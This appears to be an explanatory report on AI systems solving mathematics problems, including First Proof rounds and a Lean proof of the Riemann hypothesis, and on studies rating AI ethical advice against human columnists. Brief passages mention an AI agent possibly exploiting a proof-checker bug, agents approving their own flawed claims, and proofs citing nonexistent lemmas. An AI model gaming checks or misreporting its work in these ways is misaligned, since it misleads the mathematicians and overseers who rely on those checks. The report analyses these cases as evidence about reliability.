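*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that Ansatz, a newer UCLA harness, produced a full solution to Problem 4 in September. An AI model, rather than a panel of referees, accepted the proof. The people running the harness intervened once to make it reconsider its approach.

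### October: nine out of ten

The October round tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system, and First Proof (2026) gives the main results.

ProofCouncil, an academic harness (software around a model) now built largely on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. The harness solved two more problems for an extra $1,852, or $926 each. The organizers worry that such costs could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. A harness does not always help, since MerLean, another academic harness that uses GPT-6 Astra, solved only four.

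Humanize, which runs on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), solved none of the problems. Every solution it submitted had major errors. Its attempts cost about $2,000 in total. Reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

Anthropic's Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three problems and declined to answer five. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a declined problem scored 0. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's expected score only if the proof was more likely to be right than wrong. But the headline count includes only solutions with an average score of at least 0.5, so it treats a declined problem the same as a wrong proof. Siege solved 60% of the problems it attempted, against 70% for GPT-6 Astra, though five attempts are too few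 to tell which is more reliable.

Each problem was solved by at least one system. Only ProofCouncil solved the problems that *Continual Graph Memory* calls "flow entropy" and "Tyurin mirrors", and GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem that ProofCouncil missed. ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean ran with web search on, so conditions were not the same for all systems.

### From "humans won" to nine out of ten

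News coverage of the June round emphasized the models' shortcomings. Gulf News titled its article *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026). Nature wrote that the models "didn't live up to" the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, and Scientific American put a "C–" in its headline. No people had competed under the same conditions, so humans had "won" only in the sense that the contributors had already solved their own problems.

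A June headline about what AI could not do was a poor guide to its abilities in October. By then the best system had missed one problem, and the five systems together had solved them all.

It would still be a mistake to pool the rounds, for example by saying that ProofCouncil has solved 15 of 20 problems. Each round used new problems, and the contributors' proofs could be up to 50% longer in October than in June. Success meant a passing editorial verdict on a four-step scale in June, but an average score above a cutoff in October. There was also no reason to withhold a doubtful proof in June, while submitting one in October risked losing points. The entrants changed too. ProofCouncil, for example, was largely GPT-5.5 Pro in June and largely GPT-6 Astra in October. February's results are even less comparable, because people could help the models and nobody graded the answers.

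OpenAI's entry probably did improve between rounds, although its rise from five to seven problems solved out of ten is weak evidence by itself. A system with a constant 60% chance of solving each problem would gain at least two from one round to the next about a quarter of the time. But ProofCouncil also improved, both entries became much cheaper, and October's problems were probably no easier, since their human proofs were longer.

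### What the referees complained about

The referees repeatedly found solutions that explained easy steps at length and skipped over the hard ones. One June solution included a justification that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. On Problem 8, GPT-5.5 Pro wrote clearly about the easy material but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, which appealed to standard arguments and cited works that did not support the claim. Such a proof can look thorough on a quick reading because most of its lines are correct.

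Even correct proofs could be hard to follow. Moskowitz reports that some took mathematicians hours to decipher. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, described the difficulty of checking solutions as a main finding of the June round. Referees expected diagrams for two problems in geometry and topology, but none of the June solutions to those problems had any. One referee described GPT-5.5 Pro's proof for Problem 6 as the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out." This matters because mathematicians read proofs partly to learn why a result is true and whether the method will work elsewhere. In October, about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions still received a negative average score for exposition.

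Citations have improved more. Referees found missing or incorrect references in at least eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten June solutions, although its instructions asked for careful citations. Several solutions to Problem 2 also borrowed from the contributor's earlier paper without credit. In October, reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

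False references can hide gaps in a proof, while missing ones are unfair to other mathematicians but leave the proof intact. On Problem 3, GPT-5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness both relied on two key lemmas that they attributed to published sources. Neither lemma seems to appear in those sources, and the referees found a counterexample to the harness's version of one of them.

### How often the referees disagreed

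In June the referees rarely disagreed about whether a solution should pass. *Continual Graph Memory* lists different grades from the referees for nine of the 39 solutions. (The referees agreed on two of those, according to the organizers' written summaries, so the true number may be seven.) Only one solution, the UCLA harness's answer to Problem 7, received grades on both sides of the pass line. It was correct but badly written, and the board passed it although one referee wanted major revisions.

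*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tests proof-checking software on only 16 of the June solutions, which can make the referees seem to have disagreed much more than they did. Every referee had called three of the 16 essentially flawless and found the other 13 seriously flawed. The test therefore leaves out solutions that all the referees had graded as needing minor revisions, as well as those they disagreed on. It also excludes one error-prone system, which the numbers suggest was Momus. If so, 13 solutions from the other systems are missing, and the referees had agreed on "minor revisions" for seven of them.

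The referees could ask one another for clarification, so their agreement is not fully independent. But their review is a stricter check than letting AI agents approve their own work. The UCLA team tried that in one version of Ansatz, and the agents rejected only three of their 831 intermediate claims. A separate AI reviewer then examined 206 of the accepted claims, which were not chosen at random, and rejected 20. As a result, the team withdrew that version's supposed solution to Problem 5.

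## What do AI proofs of famous open problems add to test scores?

An open problem has no solution to leak, so a model that solves one can't have copied the answer. First Proof's problems, by contrast, all had solutions that could have leaked, even though nobody had published them. Some problems only seem open because people have overlooked a published solution, as happened with some of Erdős's, and a model could have copied those. A model that solves an open problem has also succeeded where everyone who tried before had failed, and if the proof is formal, there is no worry that a referee missed a gap.

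A model's failure to prove an open conjecture is harder to interpret than a wrong answer on a test. Somebody has already answered the test question, so a wrong answer usually shows a weakness in the model. The conjecture may be false, or proving it may need ideas that nobody will have for a century.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and every other negative even number. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

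These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below x, and under the hypothesis the estimate is off by at most about √x, ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10²⁴, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes and the error would be around 10¹². Until autumn 2026 nobody could prove anything close to this. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a partial result, published by OpenAI in October, which showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. That limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), which for the same x is 10²¹, or about 5% of the number of primes.

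On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, .... Few people were surprised that the hypothesis is true. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that computers had already checked the first 12 trillion cases, and that mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that assume it.

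Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files, containing about 17 million lines, instead of a conventional paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. No person has read all the files, so confidence in the proof rests on machine checks.

People can, however, read the statement that the files prove, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The exception for 1 is a technicality. The function is infinite there, but Lean needs every function to have a value, so the library assigns one.)

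A file could still pass Lean's check without proving the theorem if it added an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A file could also change a definition so that the same words state something easier to prove. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities compared Alpöge's theorem with a copy of the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib.

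The remaining worry is a bug in the checker itself. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner (2026, *Riemann con leche*) had not seen any agent do this without being asked, but built a checker called con-leche partly because of this worry. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. It accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's own kernel and several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

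All this took about a day. Checking a long written proof by hand takes much longer. Also on November 20, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

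The checks show that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements but proves none of them outright. A shorter version of the formal proof, posted on November 25, also passed Rubinstein's checks. It has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

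*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described the work. The proof developed from Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, and a zero repeated five times counts as five. So if a polynomial of degree 100 has a fivefold zero at every point of a certain kind, there can be at most 20 such points.

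Repeated zeros are easy to detect by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas, one of them new, that worked in a simpler "toy setting", and that he steered the work to the right setting for the full problem. Claude then came up with dozens of ideas that amazed him, and he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". One of these ideas was to imitate repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a weighted count of primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million.

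On this account, an expert number theorist chose the approach and the model supplied many of the key steps. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and we can't tell from his letter how far Claude would have got alone or with a less expert partner. An earlier attempt, which Anthropic reported in August, gives a hint. Asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but found a new result about the zeta function. Alpöge's guidance may be why the later attempt succeeded, but the mathematics had also advanced by then. The timeline in his letter begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6.

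### OpenAI's results from May to October

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Four points can give five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the count can only be slightly more than n, eventually staying below n^1.01 and below n to any other fixed power greater than 1. The disproof means that for some fixed power greater than 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more pairs than n to that power. The conjecture had been open for 80 years, and Pagel writes that mathematicians had expected it to be true. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first time a large language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

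Ten more results from an unreleased version of Astra followed in August. OpenAI said that nobody had made progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that the results included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and new bounds on how densely spheres can be packed. Willison (2026) reports a cost of less than $2,000 per problem, but Arkolith's wording could mean $2,000 for all ten. Willison also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

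In September, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that they can make a fluid's speed infinite. As Scientific American reported, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. (In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, in which no outside force drives the fluid.)

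OpenAI's proof came with Lean code, but Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the code and the written proof do not correspond. When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, it may prove the same theorem in a different way. The Lean check then confirms the theorem but is no evidence that the written argument works.

The largest release, on October 6, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved* (2026). One manuscript settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole numbers. The new proof relies on two other results from the same release, so a mistake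 in either could undermine it.

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. That share may have risen since, because OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, and 14 others had needed repairs by October 10. The share withdrawn, 3 of 722 (0.4%), is not an error rate, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts carefully in a few days.

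### Nine percent, or six

OpenAI said how many problems its model had attempted for the October release, but not for the August one. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) puts the number at about 4,000. The model produced a publishable result on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. For another 27% of the 372, the model solved only special cases. The three withdrawals barely change these figures.

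A list of successes shows what a system can do. A mathematician deciding whether to give it another problem would also want to know how many problems it tried, to judge how likely it is to succeed. August's ten results could have come from ten attempts, or from 170 at October's success rate of about 6%. At $2,000 each, 170 attempts would have cost $340,000, a small sum for OpenAI.

Suppose a mathematician has 20 open problems like those OpenAI used, and the model has an independent 6% chance of fully solving each. On average it will solve about one, and it has a 71% chance (1 − 0.94²⁰) of solving at least one, so trying all 20 is well worthwhile. But if someone's thesis depends on one particular problem, the model probably won't fully solve it.

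The cost of a solution also depends on whether failed attempts are counted. OpenAI says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million on all 4,000, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved.

Even so, 6% is not a poor score, because nobody had solved any of these problems before and no mathematician could seriously attempt 4,000 of them. The rate also depends as much on the problems as on the model. That same month, GPT-6 Astra solved seven out of ten of First Proof's problems, which mathematicians had recently solved with fairly short proofs. A longer time limit might also have raised October's rate. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the partial result on the zeta function's zeros,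 and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result needed far more than three hours of computing.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to the charge of cherry-picking. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that after earlier successes one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that were easy for it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected it to remain unsolved until 2035. This is a strong reply to the charge, although P versus NP, which people also named in advance, is still open.

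### Which model, and how much help?

A headline such as "AI solves famous problem" can describe quite different achievements, and the model involved may not be publicly available. OpenAI used unreleased models for both its August and October results, so outsiders could not rerun the problems to see how often the models succeed. In October, OpenAI said it was working to release the newer model responsibly.

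The amount of human help also varies. According to OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). People still chose the problems and wrote the prompts, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Alpöge's work with Claude involved months of expert guidance. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do by itself than the Riemann proof, which shows what a model and a leading mathematician can do together.

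Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, unlike Claude and OpenAI's models, is built only to prove theorems. When such a system solves an open problem, the result is just as true, but it gives no reason to think that a chatbot would be good at anything else. Success by a general-purpose model is weak evidence that it would be good at other tasks. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

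### How mathematicians read the results

Some mathematicians think the question of ability is settled. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Yates compares the proof to Move 37, a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be brilliant.

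Pagel calls the proof the clearest demonstration yet of how well these models reason, arguing that nobody can solve such problems by brute force. The AI systems work more like a research team, proposing a strategy, breaking the problem into smaller claims and abandoning dead ends. Pagel also counted the famous problems solved each year, using Wikipedia's list and help from Claude. People solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. The jump is too large to be an accident of the list, but three of the 13 were not yet on Wikipedia, and the total includes a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which is not a proof.

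Others ask whether the models had new ideas or combined old ones unusually well. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or connection between distant areas. It isn't yet clear whether Alpöge's proof meets this standard. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so it may be mainly a synthesis of existing work, though one so vast that it would still be beyond any one person. Alpöge's description of the chain of theta lifts suggests the proof also contains at least one surprising idea.

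The October results on the zeta function raise the same issue. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But they also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who says nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis.

It is also unclear whether AI is good at mathematics in general or mainly at problems whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* raises the second possibility about its own collection of open problems, which has to favor questions that ask for a concrete object or algorithm because software checks the answers. The October release is some evidence against that possibility. Only 78 of its 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, where a single object settles the question. Most of the others were general proofs.

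The Riemann proof is unfinished for mathematicians who value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, also cited by Torres, regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available but thinks extracting the ideas from 17 million lines will take years. Alpöge expects other people to simplify the argument massively. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* quotes Ben Green of Oxford telling a Royal Society meeting that there could be a golden age of mathematics, "but much of what we value is under threat."

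## Do people prefer AI ethical advice to an ethicist's?

Advice on whether to report a brother's tax fraud can't be checked the way a computer checks a formal proof, so researchers have mostly relied on blind ratings. In these tests, readers have rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o at least as highly as advice from newspaper columnists, including Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes The Ethicist for the New York Times. In the largest test of GPT-4 against Appiah, the model's lead was small, and readers who could see who wrote each piece of advice slightly preferred Appiah's.

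### The Moral Turing Test

A computer passes an ordinary Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the answers are about right and wrong. A machine could fail this version by giving noticeably better answers than a person would, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges say which answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

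In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried modified forms of both tests on GPT-4. Of the 299 US adults who completed their survey, 286 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each read ten pairs of short passages, one by GPT-4 and one by a person, on why an action was or wasn't wrong. Five of the actions were moral wrongs, such as armed robbery, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

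Readers compared ten pairs of passages on ten qualities and could state no preference. GPT-4's lead on a quality is the number of pairs in which a reader preferred it minus the number in which they preferred the person. The average lead was 2.96 for intelligence, 2.10 for agreement and 1.17 for virtue, with no difference in compassion. Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect, r = 0.64, but this measures how consistently readers leaned toward GPT-4, not how strongly. The median lead, averaged over all ten qualities, was 1.4 out of a possible 10.

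Only seven readers guessed at this stage that some of the passages came from AI. Once readers knew that one passage in each pair did, 80% of them picked it out more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the identification test, though it had passed the comparative one.

Aharoni and colleagues compared the AI's passages with the best of those written by 68 students in an introductory philosophy course, so the study does not show that the AI outperformed experts. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so readers were often comparing two explanations of the same verdict. Letters to an advice column are harder because people disagree about what the writer should do.

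### ChatGPT against advice columnists

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took five letters from each of ten columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist, and gave them to ChatGPT (GPT-4) without telling it to be kind or to imitate anyone. Each of 404 participants then read one letter with both replies and said which was more balanced, complete, empathetic, helpful and better overall. Participants chose ChatGPT's reply more often on all five measures.

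ChatGPT's replies were also about twice as long, averaging 281 words against 142. Howe and colleagues therefore ran a second survey, with 401 new participants and ChatGPT replies that averaged 143 words. ChatGPT again won on all five counts. The test statistics imply that about 73% of participants thought its reply was better and about 69% thought it was more empathetic.

Participants could not tell which reply came from a computer. But 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said that if they had a question of their own, a human should answer it.

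Most of these columnists are not ethicists, and only a tenth of the letters came from Appiah's column. A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Appiah alone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes GPT-4o's advantage as slight. In a separate study by Dillion's team, 501 US adults rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations above those of other participants, again by small margins.

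Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, objects to using such raters at all. Appiah may have thought long and earnestly about a problem, and someone who reads his answer quickly may have trouble accepting it. Marcus calls it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgment of casual online raters is more reliable than Appiah's.

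### GPT-4, Appiah and 17 experts

One way to meet this objection is to ask people who know more about ethics. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch did this in a pilot study in September and October 2023, reported in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026). Their raters were 100 laypeople from an online platform, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School and a panel of experts. For the panel, they invited 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, and 17 of the 18 responded.

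The pilot used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, all published after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 received one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that differences in style would not decide the result. Some raters saw one piece of advice at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw GPT-4's and Appiah's advice together and chose the more useful one. Neither group knew who had written the advice.

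GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher for usefulness than the ethicist's, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). This makes a large difference unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the two were equally useful.

Raters who saw both pieces of advice chose GPT-4's 57% of the time, a barely statistically significant preference. The figure was 59.6% for laypeople, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the MBA students, and only the laypeople's preference was significant by itself. Laypeople also gave more than half of the pilot's usable responses, so the overall figure mostly reflects their preferences.

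The experts' 55.5% comes from 11 people, because the other six scored each piece of advice separately. The confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so the result is consistent with experts choosing Appiah two times out of three or GPT-4 three times out of four. If the true rate were 55.5%, a study would need about 650 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Eleven people can't provide that many independent choices, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

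The panel's answers are evidence against the idea that any ethicist would find GPT-4's advice obviously inferior. If experts chose Appiah's advice nine times out of ten, even a panel of 11 would probably have shown that preference. But the answers can't show that GPT-4's advice is as good as Appiah's, or that ethicists in general would think so. The panel is also too small to compare pastors with professors, who may look for different things in advice.

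Meincke and colleagues conclude that AI can give ethical advice of expert quality, but they define quality as perceived usefulness. A reply can be useful because it lists the considerations clearly, even if it weighs them badly. Still, an ethicist who spotted a serious moral mistake would presumably mark the advice down, and the experts' average score was just under five out of seven.

Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reports that raters who saw both pieces of advice "could not tell the difference" between them. This is a stronger claim than saying that raters found them equally useful, because someone who finds two pieces of advice equally useful may still know which one a machine wrote.

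### Does it matter if readers know the source?

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues tested whether people would accept advice from AI. They randomly divided 642 laypeople into three groups and showed each person five of the same 20 dilemmas.

| Participants | What they saw | What they had to choose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | The dilemma only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
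| 211 | The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which advice was more useful to the reader | 46.8% |
| 212 | The dilemma and both pieces of advice, without their sources | Which advice was more useful to the reader | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% doesn't necessarily show that people view AI advice more favorably once they have read some, because the first group answered a different question from the other two. Meincke and colleagues had planned a wording closer to the first group's, and they concede that the change may explain some of the rise. A patient might find a website's explanation of a rash more useful than a doctor's and still prefer to see a doctor.

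Howe and colleagues' surveys suggest that the wording matters a lot. Their participants mostly preferred the ChatGPT advice they had just read, yet at least 77% still wanted a human to answer their own question. Similarly, 72.6% of Meincke and colleagues' first group chose a human expert before reading any advice. The comparison isn't exact, because Howe and colleagues' participants didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reply they liked.

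For four dilemmas, people chose GPT-4 less often after reading its advice. These dilemmas, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, were less emotional than the others. Appiah gave clear instructions for them, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the difference between them is much easier to interpret. Naming the sources lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points, and it lost its lead. Usefulness scores also shifted in Appiah's favor. His advice scored 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's when readers knew the sources, and there was no significant difference when they didn't.

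The third group also repeats part of the pilot with a larger sample. Laypeople preferred GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time in the pilot and 53.7% of the time in the main experiment. The second figure is probably the better estimate because it comes from over 1,000 choices. However, participants never received the planned attention checks because of a programming error, and careless answers would pull the result toward 50%.

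Other studies also find that people rate AI advice lower when they know or suspect that AI wrote it. *Me vs. the machine?* reports that participants rated ChatGPT's advice more positively than human advice only when they weren't told that ChatGPT wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 153 people read answers to moral dilemmas written by humans and by two GPT-3.5 models. Readers agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, whether or not AI had written them.

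In the most troubling dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, readers in Garcia and colleagues' study agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones. But they tended to think humans had written the answers they agreed with. It's unclear whether people reject an answer because they think a machine wrote it, or decide a machine wrote it because they dislike it. Meincke and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly choosing which readers to tell who wrote the answers.

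### Clinicians judging psychological advice

Psychological advice in a newspaper is similar to ethical advice, but its experts are easier to identify because they have licenses. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 Swedish-speaking clinicians, nearly all psychologists, to judge replies to six letters in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter. Each letter had two replies, one by the newspaper's experts and one by a version of GPT-4 that could look up 20 earlier columns and had instructions to write like the column's psychologists. The researchers removed signs of AI writing, such as bullet points.

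The clinicians scored each reply from 1 to 5, without knowing its source:

| Quality | GPT-4 | Newspaper's expert | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 0.10 |
| Understanding the writer's perspective | 3.67 | 3.39 | 0.08 |
| Sharing the writer's feelings | 3.45 | 3.05 | 0.02 |
| Wanting to help | 3.66 | 3.27 | 0.02 |

GPT-4 scored higher on all four measures, but only the last two differences, both in warmth, are statistically significant. Its lead in scientific quality, the measure closest to correctness, could be due to chance. Franke Föyen and colleagues had planned to recruit at least 64 clinicians but stopped early because of limited money and time, so the study could have missed a small difference in either direction.

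The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance, but their scores differed widely depending on which source they guessed. For sharing the writer's feelings, replies they believed came from an expert averaged 4.12, compared with 2.42 for replies they believed came from AI. That gap is about four times as large as the gap between replies that actually came from experts and those that came from AI.

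Franke Föyen and colleagues read this as a bias toward experts. Clinicians may instead have expected an expert to write the warmer reply and guessed who wrote each one on that basis. The researchers did not randomly assign clinicians' beliefs about who wrote the replies, so the data fit both explanations.

This is better evidence about expert opinion than Meincke and colleagues' panel, because it has 43 raters instead of 17 and separate scores for substance and warmth. But nobody checked the clinicians' self-reported credentials, and one author had written roughly two-thirds of the expert replies. It is also of little use for judging ethical advice, because a clinician can check whether advice on insomnia fits the evidence, while two competent ethicists can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about what to do.

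### What else might readers be rewarding?

Christian Terwiesch, who co-wrote the Wharton study, told Scientific American that the appeal of an AI's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery. A persuasive writer can convince you that the advice is good. Meincke and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and say future research should separate the substance of the advice from the writing.

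Length is the easiest alternative explanation to test, and Howe and colleagues' second survey is good evidence against it, because ChatGPT kept a clear lead when its replies were the same average length as the human ones. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4's passages were longer than the students' (405 characters to 324), and many readers later mentioned length as a clue to the source. That difference seems too small to explain the whole result, but the study can't rule out some effect.

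More evidence supports warmth as an explanation. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah. According to The Decoder, this could partly explain GPT-4o's higher ratings but was not the only factor. The clinicians preferred GPT-4 most clearly on warmth. But Aharoni and colleagues' readers saw no difference in compassion and still preferred GPT-4's passages, mainly because the passages seemed more intelligent and rational. So warmth can't be the whole explanation, at least for short passages that judge an action rather than comfort someone.

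Warmth may also be part of good advice, and it is a problem only when it keeps readers from noticing a bad answer. Someone who writes in about a parent's dementia needs kindness as well as an answer, and an ethicist who ignores this has given worse advice.

Giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate makes the comparison fairer in one way, since readers can't simply choose the livelier style. But the example also lets GPT-4 copy some of Appiah's skill, including how he organizes an answer, and a person who types a question into a chatbot doesn't get that benefit. In Howe and colleagues' study, ChatGPT did not imitate anyone and won by more, about 73% to 27%, which suggests that a model doesn't need to copy a columnist to please readers. The two studies are only loosely comparable, though, because most of the letters in Howe and colleagues' study went to columnists other than Appiah.

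Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah, in an exchange of emails, attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training. If so, GPT-4's advice may please readers because it is close to what most of them already think. Advice like that is often good, since widely shared moral views are not usually foolish. But an ethicist who reaches an unpopular conclusion for good reasons would be at a disadvantage, just as a column telling a slave owner to free his slaves might well have received low marks from a reader in 1800.

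The ratings would be more convincing if the same kind of reader could recognize moral expertise in people. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Discerning What Matters*. In one experiment, 586 laypeople compared analyses of moral scenarios written by six AI models, members of the public and professional philosophers, without knowing who or what had written each one. The researchers had picked the best human answers for each scenario. The raters judged the philosophers no better than the public on any of five skills.

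This could mean that philosophers are no better than other people at thinking through everyday moral problems, in which case outperforming one is less of an achievement than it sounds. It could also mean that philosophers are better in ways laypeople don't notice, in which case laypeople's ratings can't show that a model has matched them. Under either reading, laypeople's preference for a model's advice is weaker evidence that the model has reached an expert's level.

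Kilov and colleagues also found that how well the models did depended on the scenarios. With scenarios from earlier research, raters judged GPT-4o better than the public at identifying what was morally relevant, with an estimated 58% chance of winning a direct comparison. With new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, GPT-4o did about as well as the public, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 41% chance of winning. A letter to The Ethicist is more like the earlier scenarios, because the writer has already decided what the problem is and which facts to mention.

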